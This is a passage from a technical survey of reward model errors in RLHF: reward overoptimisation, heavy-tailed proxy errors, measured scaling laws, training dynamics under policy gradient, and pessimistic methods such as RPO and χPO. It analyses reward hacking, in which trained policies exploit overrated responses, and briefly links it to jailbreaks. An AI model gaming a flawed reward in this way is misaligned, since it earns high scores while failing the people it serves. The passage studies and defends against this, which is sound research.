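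For large problems the negative results matter more. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the responses it uses have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model that is accurate everywhere else can overrate those responses with little effect on its average error. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data may contain harmful answers in ordinary English but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If there are at least 1/ε such styles (100 when ε = 0.01), each used by a separate bad policy, then no dataset is safe, because the styles' probabilities can't add up to more than 1 and so can't all exceed ε.

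With a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy, there is again a positive result for small enough ε, but it guarantees only that the trained policy beats the reference policy. For any fixed ε, a distribution is still unsafe if it gives too little probability to the responses of some worst-case policy. For example, suppose a worthless response has reference probability p and all other responses have proxy rewards of at most 1. If the reward model gives the worthless response a score of 1 + β log(1/p), the penalised optimum produces it at least half the time, yet the mistake adds only p · (1 + β log(1/p)) to the average error. With β = 0.1 and p = one in a million, the score is 2.4 and the addition is 0.0000024. As p shrinks, the score needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while the response's weight in the average error falls in proportion to p.

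Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this result for RLHF, in which the reward model learns from comparisons between responses of the reference policy. The theorem applies if the reference policy gives every response some probability and, for each prompt, gives at least one bad response a low enough probability. A reward model can then predict the raters' choices accurately on average and lead to a policy with high regret, despite the KL penalty. Language models have so many possible responses that they very likely meet these conditions.

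These results all concern the worst case. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one harmful reward model passes the error test, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues leave open how often such reward models arise, and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They suggest that such errors might explain why jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) are so hard to eliminate, though the theorems show only that this explanation is possible.

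### Heavy-tailed errors

The score in that calculation can be arbitrarily large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed scores, meaning that very large scores are rare but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0, the probability of a score above t exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough. In that case the normalising constant Z = E_ref[exp(r̂/β)] is infinite for every β. The penalised objective then has no upper bound and the closed-form optimum does not exist, so global convergence theorems do not apply.

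Kwa and colleagues construct policies that exploit this. Start with the reference policy and raise the total probability of responses with scores above t to c/t, without changing their relative probabilities. These responses add at least c to the average score. The KL cost is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(score > t)), and for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero. For c = 10, two tails compare as follows:

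| Threshold t | KL if P(score > t) = t^(−3) | KL if P(score > t) = e^(−t) | χ² if P(score > t) = t^(−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can gain 10 in average score with almost no KL divergence. With the exponential tail, the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10. The last column shows that a χ² penalty would be large for the heavy-tailed policies. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on reward inflation for a family of divergences that includes log(1 + χ²), when tails fall like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1.

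If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy earns at most a vanishing amount of extra true reward. The heavy tail in the learned reward must then come from its errors. Despite the word "catastrophic", the true reward need not collapse in this theorem. A policy may score far higher on the learned reward with essentially no gain in true reward. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them and may instead increase both the divergence and the true reward.

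Light tails give a better result if the errors are also independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the penalised optimum then grows without limit as β goes to zero. The Gaussian case shows how. Suppose that under the reference policy the true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance s². Reweighting by exp(r̂/β) raises the average true reward by 1/β and the average error by s²/β. The divergence K is (1 + s²)/(2β²), so

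gain in true reward = √(2K/(1 + s²)).

Errors as variable as the true reward cut the gain by 29% at a given divergence, but they never reverse it.

Independence is a strong assumption, and an unbiased proxy is not enough. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true reward is a standard Gaussian. The proxy is exact when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has Gaussian noise of mean zero and variance 4 inside it, so the error averages zero at every level of true reward. But as selection favors ever higher scores, nearly all the selected responses come from inside that range and have large positive noise, so the true reward stops growing. The paper gives its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because noisy responses with a true reward near 1 reach a high score more easily than the other noisy responses.

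Bounded scores rule out heavy tails and limit how much any response's probability can rise. If the scores have a range of R, the penalised optimum gives a set of responses at most e^(R/β) times its reference probability. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, bad responses with a total reference probability of one in a million can reach a probability of at most 2.2%. At β = 0.05, the factor is nearly 500 million, so the limit is useless. In the three-response example, the rewards are bounded, but the policy still loses most of its true reward at that β. Clipping the scores can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if developers clipped its profits.

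They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 sequences sampled from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked light-tailed for the smaller model but were ambiguous for the larger one. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting, since outputting the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This evidence covers two models and a small part of the possible inputs. It also describes the scores, whereas the theorem about true reward depends on the errors, which nobody can observe directly.

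### Measured overoptimisation

Experiments had already shown that weakening the KL penalty eventually lowers the true reward. Weakening the penalty would keep helping if reward models had light tails and their errors were independent of the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline in a setting where the "true" reward was known. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied that reward in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of responses, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

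They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. Let d be the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. These curves fitted the gain in gold reward, the larger model's score:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
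- PPO: d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small d.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its initial level at twice that distance, which is four times the peak divergence. For PPO, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its initial level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the peak divergence. The distance at which PPO peaks grows exponentially with a/b, so a modest improvement in the proxy can allow much more training. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller b for PPO and nearly the same a.

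Gao and colleagues think independent noise affects a, because it reduces the gain by a constant factor at each distance, as in the Gaussian calculation. They attribute the decline, and so most of b, to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, though they do not rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

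Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but did not improve the gold reward achieved at a given divergence, so it acted like early stopping. A KL penalty and early stopping are equivalent for exact natural policy gradient, but Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings. In their experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

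Collecting new comparisons would raise true reward more than resetting the reference policy. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy on new comparisons before each, the PPO curve predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the stage distances sum to d, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also describes DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the curve is uncertain.

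Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. They prove that a policy with divergence K, chosen with the help of M comparisons, can gain at most

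σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The first limit holds because finding a much better response requires moving away from the reference policy. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N Gaussian draws is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, this divergence is about 8.

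Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the labels, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons increased 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain was close to linear in √(log M), which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in log M was almost as good (it explained 99.0% of the variance, compared with 99.2%), while fits in √M or M were clearly worse. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates π_β, but did not train a policy.

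The slow growth is consistent with the theorems on reward learning, in which errors shrink as 1/√n, because those theorems assume a reward with a limited number of features. Under that assumption, comparisons of some responses reveal the value of others. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a comparison gives no information about any other response, and generalisation enters only through the fraction p.

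All of these experiments use a model in place of human raters, so they don't capture any difference between the raters' choices and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

### Errors among the highest-scored responses

The penalised optimum weights each response by exp(r̂/β), so an error matters more the higher the score it produces. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much more. They assume that the proxy reward is a function of the true reward, and that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then puts the right set of scores on the wrong responses. Every such proxy leads to the same KL divergence at a given β, and the average true reward is

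∫ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with u from 0 to 1,

where g(u) is the true reward of responses with proxy reward u.

At β = 0.1, the true reward is 0.900 with a perfect proxy, 0.898 with a proxy that reverses the order of the worse half of responses, and 0.595 with one that reverses the better half. In the last case, as β decreases, the true reward rises to a peak of about 0.63 when β is a little above 0.2, then falls back towards the reference policy's 0.5 as β goes to zero. This rise and fall resembles the measured curves and occurs without heavy tails.

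*Chasing the Tail* concludes that a reward model needs to be accurate mainly among the best responses. The formula supports a slightly different conclusion. The weight e^(u/β) depends on the proxy reward, so what matters is the true quality of the responses that the proxy scores highest. In the three-response example, the damage comes from C, the worst response. A reward model that ranked all the excellent responses correctly could still fail if it placed a few terrible ones above them.

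The paper's experiments support the emphasis on high scores. The reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt and then refined it by looking for differences between two responses. When trained on medical questions with the first rubrics, the model won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model. It won 22.4% when the refinement used a pair of good responses, 26.5% with a pair of excellent ones, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent ones. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. The extra pairs alone accounted for over half of the rise from 26.5% to 34.4%.

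Ordinary accuracy tests mostly measure a reward model's performance on typical responses or on responses from sources other than the policy being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared the accuracy of several reward models with the gains in true reward they produced in policy gradient training, using another reward model as the true reward. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, predicted these gains much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts, and was negatively correlated with them.

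## How reward errors change the course and speed of training

Developers usually stop training long before the policy converges, so the true reward they obtain depends on the path of training as well as its end point. An error in the reward model may matter from the first update, only late in training, or never, and some errors even help.

### When the true reward falls

Consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent as the steps become very small. The policy's parameters then move at a rate equal to the gradient of the proxy objective. By the chain rule, the true reward changes at the rate

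dJ(r, π)/dt = ∇J(r, π) · ∇J(r̂, π).

This is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the same parameters, so the true reward falls exactly when the angle between them is obtuse. Here J is the average reward without a penalty. If training includes a penalty, the gradient of the penalised proxy objective replaces ∇J(r̂, π).

For one prompt and a separate logit for each response, each component of a softmax gradient is a probability times an advantage. The rate is therefore

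Σ π(y)² · A(y) · Â(y),

where A(y) and Â(y) are the advantages of y under the true and proxy rewards. At the reference policy in the three-response example, A contributes 0.00104 to this sum, B contributes 0.00100 and C contributes −0.00003. The gradients are only 16 degrees apart, although the two rewards themselves point in directions 113 degrees apart. The difference comes from the factor π(y)², which makes C almost irrelevant at first.

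The same formula explains why the true reward often rises and then falls. Write the proxy as r̂ = r + e, where e is the error. The rate becomes

‖∇J(r, π)‖² + ∇J(r, π) · ∇J(e, π).

The first term is the rate that training on the true reward would achieve. The sum is positive whenever the error's gradient is shorter than the true reward's gradient. At the reference policy, their lengths are 0.021 and 0.055. As the policy improves, the true reward's gradient shrinks because there is less left to gain, but the error's gradient need not shrink as fast. In the example, the two have nearly equal lengths and nearly opposite directions when the true reward peaks. Once the policy gives B almost all the time, the rate is approximately

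0.3 · π(A)² + 0.2 · π(A) · π(C) − 0.4 · π(C)²,

which turns negative when C becomes about 1.15 times as likely as A. Gao and colleagues measured rises and falls of this kind in language models, though their experiments did not compare the gradients.

Under natural policy gradient, the weights in the sum are π(y) instead of π(y)², so the sum becomes the same covariance that determines how the penalised optimum changes as β falls. At the start of training, C then offsets 21% of the combined contribution of A and B, compared with 1% under plain policy gradient. This is why true reward peaks at 0.61 under natural policy gradient, compared with 0.99 under plain policy gradient.

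### Turning points in the space of visit counts

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the same pattern geometrically. In a finite environment, the visit counts of all policies form a convex shape with flat sides, and every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. As in the proof of the impossibility theorem, each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest, and the angle between two such directions measures how much the rewards disagree.

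Suppose training always moves the visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the shape, this path is a straight line, and the true return rises along it if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually some visit count reaches zero, and the path hits a wall. It then follows the part of the proxy's direction that runs along the wall, where the true return may fall. The proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next, so later segments are at wider angles to the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in the true return more likely.

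To see a turn, keep the true rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, but let the proxy rewards be 1, 0.9 and 0, so that the proxy overrates the adequate answer. The rewards are 35 degrees apart. Starting from equal probabilities, the path has two segments:

| Point on the path | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
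| First wall | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped environments. For each, they drew a random true reward and mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies at various distances from it. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly, by weakening an entropy bonus or using a similar method. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Falls tended to be larger when the angle between the rewards was larger (a correlation of 0.29), while the number of states made no clear difference. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often RLHF would fail.

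Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow the path of steepest ascent. In the running example, plain policy gradient takes a different path because it barely changes the probability of a rare response. Steepest ascent in visit counts would lower the true reward from the first step, because the example's rewards are 113 degrees apart.

### An early-stopping rule and its cost

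This geometry also gives a rule for stopping before the true return can fall. Let α be an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. Moving from one policy to another changes the visit counts in some direction. If that direction is within 90 − α degrees of the proxy's direction, it is within 90 degrees of the true reward's direction, and the true return cannot fall. Otherwise, some reward within α of the proxy would fall. In terms of measurable quantities, the true return is at risk when

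(gain in proxy return)/(distance between visit counts) < sin α · (largest possible gain per unit of distance).

The rule is to stop as soon as the next segment meets this condition. The published pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round. In the two-segment example, the proxy gains 0.78 per unit of distance before the wall and 0.07 after it. Their ratio is 0.09, the sine of 5.2 degrees, so any α between 5.2 and 90 degrees stops training at the wall and keeps the true reward at 0.74. If developers assumed that α was 5 degrees, training would continue to A and the true reward would fall back to 0.50.

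The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every reward within α of the proxy. Suppose the true rewards had instead been 1, 0.6 and 0, which are only 18 degrees from the proxy. With α set to 35 degrees, the rule would still stop at the wall, with a true reward of 0.81, although continuing would have raised it to 1.

In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true return. Compared with training to the end, however, it lost on average 10% of the true reward in random MDPs and up to 44% in a grid world with a cliff. Even among runs where the true return fell, a rough linear fit suggests that stopping early gave a better result only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the full range of returns. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. They also suggest collecting more information about the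 true reward at the stopping point, then continuing training with a better proxy and a smaller α.

Developers could estimate α from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements, but if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. For language models, the angle is a poor measure of error because it gives equal weight to every possible response, and almost all of these are gibberish. A reward model that scored sensible answers perfectly but gibberish at random could be almost 90 degrees from the true reward. The rule would then stop training at the first wall, which is very close because most responses already have a probability of almost zero.

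### Errors that policy gradient mostly ignores

An analysis of a particular algorithm can be less pessimistic. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* studies gradient flow on the proxy for one prompt, with no penalty and with logits that are weighted sums of fixed features. It sorts errors by their usual effect on the true reward:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is below the starting policy's average proxy reward | Benign |
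| A wrong score for a response that the starting policy rarely gives | Benign for a limited time |
| A low score for a mediocre response that is more likely than the best one | Beneficial |
| A middling score for a bad response that is more likely than the best one | Harmful, because it slows training |
| A score for a bad response that is above the best response's score | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |

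An error that scores a response below the starting average proxy reward is usually harmless. Under gradient flow that average never falls, so the response's advantage stays negative and keeps pushing its logit down. The response can still gain probability if it shares features with responses that score well. The error also matters if the response is the best one, because training then moves the policy away from it.

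The factor π(y) in the softmax gradient also mutes errors on improbable responses, and Proposition 2 of the paper puts a time limit on this protection. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ by at most Δ, and only on a set of responses whose total starting probability is p. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector. If

p ≤ 2ε/(Δ · exp(10B²T)),

then until time T, training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce policies that differ by at most ε in the probability of any set of responses.

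The proof first bounds each logit's rate of change by 2B², so the total probability of the affected responses grows at most as fast as exp(4B²t). While this probability is small, the difference between the two gradients is also small. Small differences in the parameters can grow at a rate of up to 6B², which accounts for the rest of the exponent.

The guaranteed time is short. With separate logits, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers a response with starting probability 0.01 only until T = 0.3, which is less than one step of size 2/5. For a starting probability of 10^−470, the limit is about 108, or 270 steps. The actual protection can last much longer, as in the running example, where C does little damage during the first 700 steps. With shared features, however, the probability of a rare response can grow exponentially while training rewards common responses that resemble it.

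Natural policy gradient offers no such protection, and C overtakes B after 28 steps instead of about 1,700.

### How mediocre responses stall training

Perfectly accurate scores can also slow training. One of the paper's experiments has a best response with a true reward of 1, a mediocre response with 0.8 and three bad ones with −1. The starting policy gives the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the bad ones together 45%, so its average reward is 0. When training uses the true reward, the logit of the mediocre response initially rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The logit of the best response rises at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and its probability falls.

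This is the self-trapping that Mei and Osband describe. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves how severe it can become when each response has its own logit. Let p be the starting probability of the best response. If p is small enough and the bad responses start with a moderate probability, the probability of the best response keeps falling until all responses except the mediocre one have a total probability of at most order p^(14/13). The gradient is then at most proportional to this total, so reaching a nearly optimal reward takes time of at least order p^(−14/13). Many convergence rates depend on the lowest probability the best response ever has, and this result shows that training itself can make that probability extremely small.

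Suppose a proxy gives the mediocre response the same low score as the bad ones. Only the best response then has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the start, and training comes close to the optimum in a time of at most order 1/p. The time saved grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proven relative speedup is modest, because the ratio of the two bounds grows only as p^(−1/13). Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 2.9 when p is one in a million, though the actual delay may exceed the lower bound.

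The benefit of the underrating takes time to appear. At the starting policy in the experiment, the inner product of the true and proxy gradients is −0.0085, so training on the proxy initially lowers the true reward, whereas training on the true reward would raise it at a rate of 0.23. A very short run therefore does better with accurate scores, but a longer one can do better with the underrating.

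All this assumes that the two responses have unrelated features. If their feature vectors have a negative inner product, raising the mediocre response's logit lowers the best one's, which lengthens the delay and, from some starting points, prevents training from ever reaching the best response. If the inner product is positive, progress on the mediocre response can also help the best one. When the two are similar enough, underrating the mediocre response is no longer beneficial and can permanently keep training away from the best one. Adequate and excellent answers to the same question often have much in common, so this theorem alone does not justify lowering the scores of adequate answers.

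A moderate score for a common bad response can cause the same delay, even when the proxy correctly scores the best response highest, because the policy first concentrates on the bad one.

The paper tested a practical version of this problem by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. With partial credit, the model sometimes learned only the constraint it already satisfied more often. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model in the main example learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with unequal starting rates, however, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing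 reward failed. The starting rates therefore help predict the outcome but do not determine it.

### Accurate reward models with too little variance

Training can also be slow because the reward model barely distinguishes between the responses that the policy gives. With separate logits, the squared length of the proxy gradient is

Σ π(y)² · Â(y)² ≤ Σ π(y) · Â(y)² = Var(r̂),

where the variance is over the current policy's responses. If that variance is small, the objective is almost flat.

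Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this to neural networks that generate text one token at a time and are trained with a KL penalty. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward, whether proxy or true, by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the proxy reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this lower bound ten times as large. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the initial gradient, which is needed to rule out the gradient growing quickly.

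A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still cause this problem if it gives almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores a single good response much higher than the rest, so training finds that response quickly. Both constructions assume a policy with a separate logit for each response. Razin and colleagues also show that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because the variance of the reward depends on which responses that policy tends to produce.

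Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one raises their variance and would speed up training if the gradients were exact. In practice, it also magnifies the sampling noise in the gradient. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such scaling did not change their results.

High variance at the start does not guarantee fast training either. In the experiment with the mediocre response, the variance under the starting policy is 0.82 for the true reward and 0.19 for the proxy that underrates the mediocre response. Training on the true reward still stalls, because the variance collapses once the policy gives the mediocre response almost all the time.

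### Predicting which reward model will work

Razin and colleagues tested the role of variance by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A public reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the starting policy's own responses and others between responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true scores while preserving their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured the following for the starting policy:

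| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

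Across the six proxies, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The policy improved much more slowly when trained on the compressed reward than on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy increased the true reward more than training on the true reward itself did. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and sometimes reversed.

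Only six proxies were tested, and the negative correlations with accuracy depend heavily on the compressed reward, which nobody would use in practice. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

Another experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The best reward model differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

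*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* instead adjusts accuracy to ignore errors that are probably harmless. Its harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the starting policy's average proxy reward. In the main test, 13 reward models each trained four language models, with ArmoRM again supplying the true reward. The published results give these rank correlations between each measure and the gain in true reward:

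| Language model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The adjustment clearly raised the correlation for the two Llama models and hardly changed it for the others. With only 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. Giving more weight to comparisons between likely responses did not consistently help. The patterns were broadly similar with another dataset, another source of true reward and a GPT model as judge.

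The effect of a reward model can depend heavily on the starting policy. For example, internlm2-1_8b-reward, one of the 13 reward models, ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly for every language model. It produced the largest gain of the 13 for OLMo (0.28) and the smallest for the larger Llama model (0.22), but it lowered the true reward of the smaller Llama model by 1.9 and of Qwen by 1.0.

### Which errors matter for a given run

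Under plain policy gradient with a separate logit for each response, an error in one response's score changes the current rate of improvement in true reward by an amount proportional to that response's probability. In a short run, errors therefore matter most on responses the starting policy already gives often. If the scores of those responses vary too little, the run may also end before the policy has changed much. In a somewhat longer run, common responses with above-average scores can slow progress, whether or not those scores are right.

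Rare responses that the proxy reward overrates matter only if the run lasts long enough for them to become common. A response with starting probability p and a proxy advantage that stays near a becomes common after a time of order 1/(pa) under plain policy gradient and log(1/p)/a under natural policy gradient. If p is one in a million and a = 0.2, these times are about 5 million and 69. Neither estimate exactly fits the algorithms used in practice for RLHF, because clipping in PPO can favour rare responses over common ones, and shared parameters can raise the probabilities of many similar rare responses together.

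## Training methods with guarantees against a wrong reward model

Developers seldom know in advance which responses their reward model overrates. Some training methods therefore guard against a set of possible errors, using only the comparisons already collected. Others collect new labels where an error would be most harmful.

### Pessimism through a supervised loss

Pessimistic methods search the rewards that fit the comparisons for each policy's worst case, which is impractical when the rewards are neural networks. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, build the search into a single objective. The policy π maximises, and an adversarial reward r̂ minimises,

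η · (E_π[r̂] − E_base[r̂] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r̂).

L(r̂) is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, and η > 0 sets how much fit the adversary may give up to lower the policy's value. E_base is an average over baseline responses, such as the preferred responses in the data. If there were no baseline, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without worsening the fit.

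A short derivation turns this into a practical loss. Suppose that the order of maximising and minimising makes no difference. For a given r̂, the best policy is then π_β, whose penalised value is β log Z, so the bracket becomes β log Z − E_base[r̂]. The formula for the optimum gives r̂(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. After substitution, log Z cancels and the bracket is

β · E_base[log π_ref(y) − log π_β(y)].

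The first term is fixed, so the adversary minimises L(r̂) − ηβ · E_base[log π_β(y)]. Written in terms of the policy, L is the DPO loss, and the other term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

DPO's loss allows probability to shift towards responses that raters never compared. RPO's supervised term discourages this shift, because halving the probabilities of both compared responses raises RPO's loss by ηβ log 2.

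The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the fitted class and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. With n comparisons, the loss in true reward relative to any policy π is then at most of order

((1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + KL(π ‖ π_ref)) / √n,

where C measures how well the comparisons cover π and ι grows with the size of the reward class. Set C and ι to 1, ignore the KL term and include the paper's constants. The bound then falls below R, the most that any policy could lose, after about 290 comparisons if R = 1, but only after 30 million if R = 5. If the true reward lies outside the class, the theorem gives no bound. The supervised term still pulls the policy towards the baseline responses, which helps only if they are good.

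Exchanging the maximum and minimum requires a convexity condition on the reward class that linear reward models satisfy but neural networks generally do not. The theorem sets β to 1/√n, but in the experiments Liu and colleagues kept the β they used for DPO and chose η = 0.005 by its performance on test data.

The RPO experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. On 150 held-out prompts per model, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% and 54% of the time, with a standard error of about 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 23.3% with RPO and 21.2% with DPO for one model, and 15.5% and 15.4% for the other. The probability of the preferred responses also stayed higher during training with RPO than with DPO. These results are consistent with less overoptimisation, but the experiments had no gold reward to measure it.

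### A penalty that matches the error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is the wrong shape. By the earlier Cauchy-Schwarz bound, a reward model with root-mean-square error ε on the reference policy's responses misjudges a policy's average reward by at most ε√D, where D = 1 + χ². Suppose that training maximises the average proxy reward minus βD. The loss in true reward relative to any policy π* is then at most

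ε√D* + βD* + (ε√D̂ − βD̂),

where D* belongs to π* and D̂ to the trained policy. The bracket can never exceed ε²/(4β), however far the policy has moved, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. KL offers no such protection, since it is at most log D. With β = ε/(2√D*), the whole bound is 2ε√D*.

In the three-response example, ε is 0.117. Taking "always B" as the target gives β = 0.0175. The penalised optimum then earns a true reward of 0.82, while the bound guarantees only 0.22.

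χPO doesn't use a separate reward model. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y)/π_ref(y) with z + log z, and it clips large reward differences. The z term comes from a χ² penalty and the log z term from a KL penalty. The KL penalty is included because a χ² penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the reward can no longer be recovered from the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the new optimum multiplies a response's probability by at most about 11, up to a constant, while the KL optimum can multiply it by 22,000.

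With n comparisons and a suitable β, the loss against any policy is at most of order e^(2R) · √(D*/n), ignoring factors that depend on the size of the policy class and the range of its implied rewards. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry raters and a policy class that contains the optimum for the true reward under the combined penalty. It does not require convexity, but the bound has no term for a true reward outside the class. The best β depends on the value of D* for the policy that developers hope to match, and they do not know that value.

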